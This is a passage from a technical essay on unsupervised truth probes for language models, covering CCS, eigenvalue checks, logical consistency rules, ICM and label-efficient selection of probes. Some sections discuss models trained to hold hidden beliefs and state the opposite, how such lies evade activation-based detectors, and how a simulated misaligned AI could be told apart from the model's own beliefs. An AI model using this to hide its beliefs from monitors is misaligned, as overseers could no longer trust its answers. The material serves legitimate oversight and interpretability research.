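The eigenvalues are the most useful part for a user without labels. If the halves of each pair differ in just one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem plotted the ten largest eigenvalues for every dataset. The first clearly stood out on Amazon reviews, the first two stood out on COPA, and the values declined gradually on SNLI. The datasets where CCS's accuracy depended on the seed were those with flatter eigenvalues. Schouten and Bloem judged the plots by eye and proposed no threshold.

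A simple model shows why the two go together and where the diagnosis fails. Suppose activations represent an opinion as ±a along one direction and an unrelated truth feature as ±1 along an orthogonal direction, and both flip perfectly. Their eigenvalues are 2a² and 2.

- If a is 1, the eigenvalues are equal, and so is the value for every direction in between. A direction halfway between the two features gives the right answer when truth and opinion agree and an output of zero when they don't, so with guessing it is right on 75% of questions. Small accidents of sampling decide which direction comes first.
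- If a is 3, the eigenvalues are 18 and 2. The plot shows one dominant feature, every seed should find it, and that feature is the opinion.

A small gap between the first two eigenvalues suggests that the dataset contains several features, but a large gap doesn't show that the leading one is truth. The gap resembles stability across seeds in this respect, but it takes less compute, and the eigendecomposition also gives the competing directions.

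COPA is a real example of the first kind. Each question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. CCS averaged 59% at the answer token, with a best run of 68%, and the leading eigenvector reached only 53%. Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions with the most extreme scores along that eigenvector and found it tracked sentiment. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the answer that the guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the answer that they were gracious scored −2.3. In all ten high-scoring examples they list, the more unpleasant option gets the high score, but by common sense it is the more likely option in only three.

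This reading is based on inspecting examples, since they did not measure how well the eigenvector predicts sentiment labels. It is still convincing, because most of the listed questions with weak scores offer two options with similar sentiment, such as whether a car accelerated or its door opened. The second eigenvector predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run. The activations therefore contained information about the right answer, but the criterion ranked that direction second.

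A user without labels would have learned from the eigenvalues on COPA that the answers differed in more than truth. But the ranking would have led the user to the first eigenvector, the sentiment direction, and the eigenvalues gave no reason to prefer the second. The first ordinary principal component of the pair differences was also not the best choice in several cases. At the answer token, the first component reached 54% on COPA and 49% on RTE, while the second reached 71% and 68%. On comparisons at the full stop, the first reached 56%, while the fourth reached 94%, the highest of the top five.

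Rejecting every probe trained on data without a clear leading eigenvalue can also discard accurate ones. SNLI had some of the flattest eigenvalues, yet the leading eigenvector was right on 82% of its questions at the answer token. When the eigenvalue plot is flat, it is better to repair the data. On COPA, one could rewrite the options so that both are equally pleasant or unpleasant, then check whether a single eigenvalue stands out.

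Sometimes researchers want several features to appear. Schouten and Bloem used four versions of each city statement, saying that the city is or is not in either the right country or a wrong one. Three eigenvectors separated the statements cleanly. The first separated them by whether they were true, the second by whether they would be true without the negation, and the third by whether they contained a negation. Truth came first this time, but Schouten and Bloem could identify it only because they knew which statements were true. The second direction is also truth-like, and it separates statements without a negation in the same way as the first.

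## Further consistency requirements

In the city data, the runner-up direction would give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same answer. Requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite answers would rule out that direction without any labels. Burns and colleagues name extra consistency constraints as one straightforward way to improve CCS, and Burns hoped to combine enough properties that only the truth would satisfy them all.

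### Counting the coherent labellings

Ten logically independent propositions can have any combination of true and false labels. Joining each pair with "and" gives 45 more statements, and without any rules, the 55 statements have 2⁵⁵ possible labellings. If "A and B" must be true exactly when A and B are both true, the labels of the ten propositions determine the other 45. Only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labellings then remain, about one in 35 trillion.

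Adding more rules of this kind doesn't reduce the number of coherent labellings. Including the 45 statements that use "or" raises the number of unrestricted labellings to 2¹⁰⁰, but the same ten answers settle those statements too, so there are still 1,024 coherent labellings. One of these is the truth, and ten others are wrong about a single proposition. Since none of the 1,024 contains a contradiction, logic alone can't identify the true one.

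Propositions that depend on each other have fewer coherent labellings. If the ten propositions are that a city has more than one million inhabitants, more than two million, and so on up to ten million, then each implies the ones before it and only 11 labellings are coherent. Each corresponds to a different population range, and the user would still have to find out which range is correct to choose among them.

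### Conjunction settles the sign

Requiring consistency on conjunctions determines which of a probe's two answers means "true". Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. A probe with the answers swapped labels A false, B true and "A and B" true. These labels violate the rule that a conjunction is true only when both parts are true, and fit the rule for "or" instead.

The mirror image breaks the rule only when one of A and B is true and the other is false. If k of the ten propositions are true, it therefore breaks the rule for k(10 − k) of the 45 conjunctions. That is 25 conjunctions if half of the propositions are true, and none if all ten are true or all ten are false.

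Burns and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix. If a probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so their conjunction ("A and B") is false and their disjunction ("A or B") is true. The group in which the probe puts the conjunction is therefore the false one. They say this is possible in principle if the model can evaluate whether conjunctions are true. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 workshop paper by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

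*CCS on compound sentences*, a forum post, gives an idea of how well probes handle such statements. It joins pairs of answers from TruthfulQA with "and" or "or", and uses labels to make half of the statements in each set correct. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of CCS probes trained only on the simple statements, along with two baselines:

| Test statements | CCS, Llama 2 70B | CCS, Llama 3 70B | Random probes, Llama 3 70B | Supervised probe, Llama 3 70B |
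|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 75.9 | 75.9 | 65.4 | 97.7 |
| Joined with "and" | 74.8 | 75.0 | 57.3 | 97.2 |
| Joined with "or" | 63.8 | 61.0 | 55.1 | 96.9 |

The probes were about one percentage point less accurate on conjunctions, which is still accurate enough for choosing a sign. Suppose a probe is right on 76% of simple statements and 75% of conjunctions, its errors are independent, and half of the simple statements are true. When the probe puts the two statements in a pair into different groups, it would put their conjunction in the false group about 66% of the time. A vote over 100 separate such pairs would choose the right sign more than 99.9% of the time.

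Centring could spoil this. Conjunctions of split pairs are mostly false, so subtracting their own means would remove much of the difference in truth, as it does for any unbalanced set. The user could instead take the means from conjunctions of pairs the probe puts in the same group. With the accuracies above, about 32% of those are true whichever sign is right, compared with 18% for split pairs, so centring would still remove some of the difference, but less.

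Results were much worse for disjunctions. *CCS on compound sentences* attributes this to the ambiguity of "or", which can either allow or exclude both parts being true, but the supervised probe's 97% accuracy suggests that the model handles the ambiguity well enough. Whatever the cause, a strict test with "or" would reject useful probes. If its errors were independent, a probe that is right on 76% of simple statements and 61% of disjunctions would obey the rule for "or" only about 56% of the time.

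### Putting conjunction into the loss

A user could also train on the rule instead of checking it afterwards. *CCS on compound sentences* suggests adding a term such as

[p(A and B) − p(A) × p(B)]²

This penalty term distinguishes a probe from its mirror image. If a probe outputs 1 for A, 0 for B and 0 for their conjunction, the penalty is 0. Its mirror image outputs 0, 1 and 1, which gives a penalty of 1.

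The term might replace the confidence term of CCS. In a comment on possible improvements, Burns first doubted this but then decided that it had a reasonable chance of working. A constant output p must satisfy p = 1 − p to be consistent under negation, which gives 0.5, and p = p² to satisfy the new rule, which gives 0 or 1, so no constant satisfies both. A probe could still satisfy both rules by recognising only the form of the text, outputting 0.5 for every simple statement, 0.25 for every conjunction followed by "Yes" and 0.75 for every conjunction followed by "No". Centring the conjunctions separately would prevent a linear probe from doing this, because it makes the mean logit equal on the two halves.

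However, the product is correct only for propositions that are probabilistically independent. If a model assigns a 50% probability to "the suspect was in Paris" and 50% to "the suspect was in France", the probability of both is 50%, not 25%. The term would penalise this coherent answer. A safer version would penalise p(A and B) only when it exceeds the smaller of p(A) and p(B), or falls below p(A) + p(B) − 1, since coherent probabilities never do either.

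### A probe for the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta. Each contrast pair was a plain sentence and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Across many variations, the probes consistently reached a low loss, but their accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%.

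| Layer (of 60) | Loss | Accuracy | Average output without negation | Average output with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 57% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.60 |

These losses are tiny compared with the loss of 0.2 for a constant answer. In the first two rows, the probe detects whether the sentence contains a negation. In the third, it detects something else unrelated to truth.

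The probes in the table had a hidden layer of 100 units, and centring is much less effective against such probes than against linear ones. After centring, a linear probe has the same mean logit on both halves of its training pairs, so it could hardly have separated the negated sentences this cleanly. The averages are therefore better evidence about the loss than about the usual linear version of CCS, although Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes across their variations.

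A conjunction rule would not have exposed this probe, which accepts sentences without negations and rejects sentences with them. A conjunction contains a negation exactly when at least one of its parts does, so the probe accepts the conjunction exactly when it accepts both parts, as the rule requires. A disjunction rule would expose the probe, because the probe would reject "The earth is flat or the earth is not flat" even though it accepts "The earth is flat."

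Negation can also expose bad probes that were trained with labels. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on true and false sentences, nearly all without negations. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a subject not included in training, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions of such facts. A user could have discovered this failure without labels for the test sentences, by noticing that the probes often gave a sentence and its negation the same answer.

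### Measuring consistency when the statement is negated

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, turn this kind of check into two scores. They pair a safe statement with a harmful one that contradicts it, such as a claim that a group is inferior and its denial, and add "Yes" or "No" to each. Let a and b be a CCS probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and c and d its outputs for the harmful one. The scores are

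Polar Consistency = ½[(a − d)² + (b − c)²] × sign(a − c) × sign(d − b)

Contradiction Index = ac + bd

Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so a should be close to d and b close to c. Polar Consistency is then near zero, and it turns negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate the scores with simulated outputs:

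| Pattern | a | b | c | d | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |

The first two rows represent opposite beliefs but have nearly the same scores, because reversing a probe never changes its Polar Consistency and changes its Contradiction Index only if its outputs for "Yes" and "No" don't add up to 1. The scores therefore cannot determine whether a high output means true or false. Polar Consistency is also insufficient without the Contradiction Index, because a probe that always outputs 0.5 gets a perfect Polar Consistency score of 0.

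Across 16 models, instruction-tuned versions generally scored better than base versions. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This changed Polar Consistency by 0.27 and the Contradiction Index by 0.32 on average in the larger models, while switching between two ways of building the pairs changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. They conclude that the scores respond to meaning rather than surface patterns.

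The control shows that "not" affects the probes' outputs, but a probe that merely detected the word would respond the same way. On Sadiekh and colleagues' dataset of negated pairs, a probe that accepts every statement without "not" and rejects every statement with it would score perfectly on both measures. It would separate safe from harmful statements only about 53% of the time, since "not" appears in about half of each kind. They avoid such probes in the control by keeping only layers where this accuracy reached 62.5%, but calculating it requires labels.

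### Coherent people

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no coherence test can isolate truth. For example, a probe might track whether a sentence is "true and commonly believed", and the probabilities of this and its opposite add up to 1, as they do for any proposition. They accept that requiring a probe to satisfy all the axioms of probability would rule out some alternatives to truth, but say that this would not come close to isolating truth.

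Their conclusion seems right, but the example doesn't support it well. CCS compares a probe's output on a sentence with its output on the negated sentence, and the negation of "x is true and commonly believed" is not "not-x is true and commonly believed". When x is true but few people believe it, a probe for "true and commonly believed" breaks the negation rule by rejecting both x, because it is unpopular, and not-x, because it is false.

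Majority opinion, another of their examples, usually obeys the negation rule but can break the conjunction rule. Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second only A, and a third only B. Two of the three believe A and two believe B, but only one believes "A and B". Checking the conjunction rule as well can therefore rule out a probe that tracks majority opinion when people disagree.

Further consistency requirements can't rule out the beliefs of any simulated person whose views are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect richer rules to eliminate trivial distractors such as added words, but not the beliefs of simulated people. In the count above, the 1,024 survivors include the views of every simulated person who is coherent about the ten propositions.

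Some simulated people would fail, though. A character who says the opposite of the truth about every statement on some subject would break the conjunction rule whenever exactly one conjunct is true. A character who sincerely holds false beliefs, or who lies by telling one consistent story, would pass. Real people are not perfectly coherent, so a faithful simulation might fail on difficult compounds, but the model's own representation of truth might fail on them too.

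Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, argued in a 2022 reply to Burns that other truth-like features would not be a big problem if the model represents truth very simply, for example along one direction. Answers computed to look like the truth would be much harder to read off than a representation that simple, and stricter consistency checks should easily rule out cruder imitations. He thought it more likely than not that models would represent truth this simply, at least for some time after passing human level, but found it less clear why a model would do so for facts that no human understands.

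Christiano's appeal to simplicity is a good reply to the worry about elaborate imitations of truth. It is less convincing against simulated people, because a model may represent their opinions as simply as it represents truth. A linear probe predicted Alice's stated verdict accurately, though word matching may explain that result. If truth and a person's opinion each lie along one direction, simplicity doesn't favor either. Christiano's argument therefore also needs the premise that few believers have their own direction in ordinary text. Burns assumed something close to this when estimating that only a few bits would remain.

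### Burns's proposals for the last few bits

Burns sketched two ways to choose among the remaining candidates without labels. Both rely on differences between the speakers a model might represent, rather than on logic alone.

#### Human opinion should be unsure where only the model knows

Suppose a highly capable model has two truth-like features, one for what a human would say and one for what the model itself believes, and a search has found both. The user then proceeds as follows:

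1. Collect questions that the model can answer but no human can.
2. Apply both probes to these questions.
3. Choose the probe that gives confident answers. The other should hover around 50%, because humans don't know.

The proposal assumes that the model represents people as undecided on questions they can't answer. But people often have firm opinions on such questions, so a probe for a confident astrologer's views would beat one for the model's own cautious estimates. The user must also find questions that the model can answer and people can't. If the model doesn't know the answers either, its own estimates should be uncertain too, and the test would favour the probe for the most opinionated person's views. Firm answers need not reflect knowledge, as the bootstrapped prompting method showed when it sorted political claims with no correct answer.

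CCS adds another difficulty because its confidence term pushes every output towards 0 or 1. A fairer test would compare each probe's confidence on hard questions with its own confidence on easy ones. If one probe's average absolute logit falls from 3 on easy questions to 0.3 on hard ones, while another's falls from 3 to 2.4, the first has kept 10% of its confidence and the second 80%. This comparison doesn't depend on either probe's scale, but it doesn't solve the problem in the astrologer example.

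#### A liar's lies should be easier to predict from its own representations

Burns's second case is harder. One candidate is again what the model believes, and the other is what the model thinks a misaligned AI would say. Both are knowledgeable, so confidence won't separate them. Burns suggests using the fact that lying is deliberate:

1. List the statements on which the two candidates disagree. If one of them is honest, these are exactly the statements on which the other lies.
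2. Train one classifier to predict the disagreements from the representations behind the first candidate, and another to predict them from those behind the second.
3. The candidate whose representations predict the disagreements better is the liar, because a deliberate liar has to keep track of when it is lying.

The user doesn't need to know which statements are true, but must be able to separate the representations behind the two candidates, which is difficult when both are directions in the same activations. The simulated liar must also represent that it is lying. A character who sincerely believes falsehoods isn't lying, so there is nothing for the test to detect. The test could even pick the wrong candidate if the honest speaker is a fact-checker who tracks when the other speaker lies.

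Burns offered this as a rough sketch, and recent work on lie detection gives mixed evidence for its main premise. Cooney (*Did you lie?*, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of which use activations, on 31 open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt gave the model a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, and checked for that belief in their written reasoning. The two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse on these models.

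The first result offers Burns some support, because a simulated liar resembles the prompted models more than the trained ones. The second result suggests that a model can learn to lie in a way that current probes can't easily detect. Only a detector that read the model's reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and Cooney attributes this partly to having used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

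### Searching for labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which still uses logical consistency but relies mostly on the language model's own predictions. ICM searches directly for a labelling and then fine-tunes the model on it, so it doesn't need a probe.

Let D be a set of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The score to maximise is

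U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each example, the model takes all the other examples and their labels as input and assigns a probability to that example's label. I(D) is the number of logical contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same maths problem as correct. The constant α is usually 50.

If the model predicts each of four labels with a probability of 0.9, the sum of their log probabilities is 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42. If the four labels are arbitrary and each has a probability of 0.5, the sum is about −2.77. A labelling therefore scores well when its labels seem to follow a single concept that the model can recognise from examples.

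Trying every labelling is impossible, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for the two examples involved and keep the best.
4. Accept the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount δ, accept it with probability e^(−δ/T), where T shrinks over time so that the search becomes stricter.

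Logical consistency has little effect on the score itself. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, but with α at 50, raising one label's probability from 0.90 to about 0.94 is still enough to offset a contradiction. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so the third step repairs them directly.

The results are much better than those of CCS. These accuracies, in per cent, come from Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters for maths and 70 billion for the other tasks:

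| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on external labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The last column uses correct labels for the first two tasks and ordinary human annotations for the third. The CCS figures come from the best layer and the better sign, so they already include some help from labels. But CCS also depends on the prompt. In the tests of compound sentences, which used a prompt with worked examples, it reached 76% on TruthfulQA, still well below ICM.

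Removing the logical rules made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. On Alpaca the rules were essential, because without them the search nearly always gave every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is the main reason for their method's success, and that it probably enforces subtler kinds of consistency than anyone could write down as rules.

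ICM also has a way to settle the sign, because its labels are the words "True" and "False" and the model has learned from ordinary text how people use them. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. But this approach relies on the model's predictions of text, which Burns and colleagues deliberately avoided because those predictions partly reflect what people say. If the model simulates a person, that person's answers can be very easy to predict from one another, as when a few statements from a flat-earther make the next one easy to guess.

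ICM mostly rejected the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA, which is encouraging. But this may be a fairly easy case, because misconceptions about medicine, law and history don't come from a single worldview, so they probably predict each other less well than the true answers do. A harder test would take all the false answers from a single coherent ideology.

Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels worked substantially better as examples for the model than correct labels they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes probably follow a pattern too, which makes them harder to notice than random errors.

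*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to a whole set of answers. The more probable the set, the shorter its description in a code based on the model, so a set with a probability of 2⁻²⁰ takes 20 bits. Maximising coherence therefore means choosing the simplest labelling under this code, which returns to Christiano's appeal to simplicity. The paper proves that this succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the correct answers. On subjects where most written text is mistaken, the simplest labelling may well contain the same mistakes.

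Wen and colleagues built a case where the model's expectations didn't help. They paired poems so that only one in each pair mentioned the sun, labeled that one better, and told the model only to judge which was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The method also performed poorly on some realistic tasks. When they trained models based on Claude 4 Sonnet to judge chatbot replies, most did little better than chance on two difficult test sets, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

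## How much outside information the choice needs

Burns hoped to supply the last few bits of information without labels. A user who doubts this will work can label some questions instead, because people can usually check at least part of a dataset. A few dozen labels can be enough, though not in the case that motivated this research.

### A bound on the number of labels

Suppose a user has K candidate probes. One is right on every question the user can label, and each of the others is wrong on at least a fraction d of those questions. The user labels n of these questions, drawn at random, and discards every probe that gets any of them wrong.

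1. A wrong probe gets a random question right with probability at most 1 − d. It therefore survives all n labels with probability at most (1 − d)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−dn).
2. There are K − 1 wrong probes, so the chance that at least one survives is less than K e^(−dn).
3. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(K/δ) / d

This is a standard result in learning theory. With d = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it gives the third column below:

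| Candidates | Bits | Labels if the right probe is perfect | Labels if it only errs less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 53 | 1,060 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 116 | 2,308 |
| 2²⁰ | 20 | 185 | 3,694 |

Doubling the number of candidates adds only about seven labels. Burns allowed for ten bits and Roger estimated at least 20, a difference of about 69 labels. Choosing among 2⁵⁹⁴ memorised labellings would take 4,164 labels, far more than the 600 needed to label every training question.

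The share d matters much more than K. If every wrong probe errs on at least 3% of questions instead of 10%, choosing among 1,024 candidates requires 385 labels instead of 116. The user can influence d by grouping candidates that give nearly the same answers, as measured by D, and then choosing among the groups.

Assuming that the right probe makes no errors is a strong assumption. A truth probe with 95% accuracy would classify all 53 labeled examples correctly only about 7% of the time, so the rule would usually reject it. A safer rule keeps the probe with the fewest errors. If the right probe's error rate is at least g lower than every rival's, then by Hoeffding's inequality 2 ln(K/δ)/g² labels are enough. The last column of the table uses g = 0.1. These are worst-case figures, and typical cases need far fewer labels. For two probes with accuracies of 95% and 85% and independent errors,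 roughly 100 labels would be enough.

### When no number of labels is enough

Suppose one probe tracks what the model believes, another tracks what people say, and the two differ only on questions that nobody can answer. Both are right on every question that anyone can label, so d is zero on those questions. The bound is then infinite, and no number of labels can distinguish the two probes.

Mistaken labels can also lead the user to choose the wrong probe. If 10 out of 200 labels repeat a popular misconception, a perfect truth probe appears to make 10 errors, while a probe for popular opinion appears to make none. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only increase the user's confidence in the wrong probe.

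The user can rule out a probe for popular or outdated opinion with expert labels on questions that most people get wrong, or on beliefs that people once held and have since given up. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to separate statements that people of a past era believed from statements that were false for that era, and found its direction nearly orthogonal to that of a truth probe. As with the 20 orthogonal probes, this doesn't prove that the two give different answers, but a user could check that directly on statements whose truth is now known. Neither kind of label can rule out a probe for the opinions of today's experts, because those experts supply the labels.

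### Labelling where the candidates disagree

A label helps the user choose between candidates only if they answer that question differently. If two candidates differ on 10% of questions, about nine in ten random labels won't help. The user can find the questions they disagree on without any labels, and if one candidate is perfect, labeling just one of those questions will identify it.

With more candidates, the best question splits the remaining ones evenly, since either answer eliminates half of them. Choosing among 1,024 candidates then takes ten labels instead of 116, and choosing among 2²⁰ takes 20 instead of 185. Each label provides one bit, the most a yes/no answer can provide. But questions that split the candidates evenly may not exist. If only one candidate differs from the rest on each question, a label will usually eliminate only that candidate.

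Eliminating a probe after one mistake is also riskier here than with random labels, because two probes that track truth equally well tend to disagree on questions near their boundaries, where noise determines the answer. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, used a rule that lets a good candidate recover from a mistake. Each correct answer multiplies a candidate's odds of being the best by (1 − ε)/ε, where ε is a constant set in advance, so with ε = 0.1 the odds are multiplied by nine. They tested the method on more than 1,500 pretrained classifiers and 16 datasets. Choosing informative questions reduced the number of labels needed to find the best classifier by up to 94% compared with the strongest alternative.

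Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, also use the candidates' agreement. Their method has four steps:

1. Combine the candidates' predictions into provisional labels, and use these for a first estimate of how often each candidate errs.
2. Calculate the probability that each candidate is the best.
3. For each unlabelled question, work out how much its label would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best.
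4. Ask a person to label the most informative question, update the estimates, and repeat from the second step.

On 26 tasks involving images and text, the method found a classifier within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. Truth probes would probably need more labels. The classifiers in these tests were built for their tasks, so their consensus was a sensible starting point. But in a pool of 45 opinion probes and 5 truth probes, the provisional labels would follow the opinion probes, and the first real labels would have to correct this error.

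A person must also be able to answer the chosen questions. A truth probe and a probe for popular opinion disagree on exactly the questions most people get wrong, so the most informative questions are often the hardest to label. A user should therefore look for disagreements among the questions that somebody can check. If there are none, d may be zero.

### Easy labels and quirky models

If people can label only easy questions, they hope that a probe that does well on those will also do well on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using the Alice and Bob models that EleutherAI later used for VINC-S. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models. In the addition task, for example, Alice judges sums correctly, while Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one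 too high.

Each dataset has its own measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in an addition problem. The easiest quarter of its questions counts as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The later test of VINC-S used the same setup.

Each probe's reported result is how much of the gap it closes between an AUROC of 0.53, from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and an AUROC of 0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts.

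| Method | Gap closed, trained on Alice's easy questions | Gap closed, trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | Not tested |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% | Not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| CRC-TPC | 54% | 36% |

The best supervised probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on questions harder than any it had trained on. Methods that need no labels can train on every question, including the hard ones, but the last column shows that, surprisingly, doing so made them much worse, even though Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to set the sign. This is probably because the full set contains Bob's contexts, where a probe could track Bob's answer instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and CRC-TPC "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

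These results are encouraging for easy labels, but the labels alone can't explain them. Alice is always right, so on her questions the correct answer and the model's output are the same, and d between them is zero. Mallen and colleagues point out this ambiguity. On Bob's questions, middle-layer probes mostly followed the correct answer, while later-layer probes sometimes followed the output. The training labels in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals had the same ambiguity, and the probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards. In both cases, something other than the labels must have decided the outcome, such as the layer or the way the model learned to give false answers.

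For CCS and CRC-TPC, performance on Bob's hard questions closely tracked performance on Alice's easy ones, whereas supervised probes with similar scores on the easy questions could score very differently on the hard ones. A small set of labels for easy questions may therefore be a better guide for choosing among CCS probes than among supervised ones, although the best CCS probes were still worse on average.

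### Whether truth directions transfer

Results outside the quirky models are more mixed, and some failures show which alternatives to truth the easy labels could not rule out. Canavan and colleagues' easy dataset consists of number comparisons, all stating that one number is larger than another. Such a statement is true exactly when the first number is larger, so a probe for "the first number is larger" would get every label right but would misclassify every statement with "smaller than".

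*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published results for transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements with those of a decoder given only the wording. On "smaller than" statements, the decoder's accuracy was 0%, compared with 7% for a truth probe on Llama-2-13B and 55% for one on the 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's probe had evidently learned something close to the order of the numbers. A few labelled "smaller than" statements would have revealed this problem, whereas many more "larger than" statements would not.

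Negation causes the same trouble in early layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained supervised probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements about which country a city is in. The probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated versions of the statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. All of these layers would seem about equally good if they were tested only on labelled statements without negations.

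The difficulty of the statements also matters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had found that probes transfer well across simple logical changes but less well to broad question-answering datasets. Poulis and colleagues tested whether the number of reasoning steps was responsible by keeping the subject fixed and making the task harder. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the information was present, but training on the easier statements had not located it. In arithmetic, probes trained on statements with two operations stayed below 0.65 on statements with three. Harder statements are also longer, which may account for part of the decline.

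How well a probe transfers between subjects depends on how similar the subjects are. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. Probes transferred among three datasets of general factual questions, but the biology and maths datasets were not part of this group. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Performance still dropped a lot when the researchers trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, or when they searched for the best combination of the other six probes. These results bear on truth probes only indirectly, because judging a model's own answers differs from judging a given statement.

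Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Their probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. But the same probes scored about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, and when the prompt told it to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as a lie. A single probe trained on all the datasets still did well on all of them.

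The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ying and colleagues show that one direction can work in every domain, but they used labels from every domain to find it. Azizian and colleagues tested the harder case, in which one domain has no labels, and found that labels from the other domains were a poor substitute. A user who has only easy labels faces this harder case.

Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts transfer almost perfectly. For two probes with weights w₁ and w₂, it is

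w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer performance, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and calculating it requires no labels. But the second probe in each comparison had trained on labels from the test domain and was nearly perfect there, so agreeing with it is almost the same as being right. A user who lacks those labels has no such probe to compare with.

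These failures suggest spreading labels across different kinds of question, so that each likely rival feature predicts the wrong label for some of them. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) does this by balancing its training labels so that features of the answer alone don't predict correctness.

### Labels hidden in label-free results

Published tests of label-free methods often use labels. Kay and colleagues describe the same contradiction in research on adapting classifiers to new data "without labels", where success depends heavily on using labelled validation sets to choose the model. Using labels to score a finished probe is harmless, but using them to shape the candidates, the data or the reported answers can make a selection criterion look better than it would be in practice.

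The sign is the most familiar example. When Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon reviews and applied it to other datasets, its average accuracy was 71.8%, slightly above the 71.2% they got by training and testing on the same dataset. If they chose the better sign separately for each test set, as in their main results, a probe whose meaning reversed from one dataset to the next would still have seemed to transfer. Choosing the sign this way would also have raised the AUROC of the early-layer probes that ranked negated statements backwards from 0 to 1. Mallen and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test by choosing the sign on Alice's easy questions and keeping it for Bob's.

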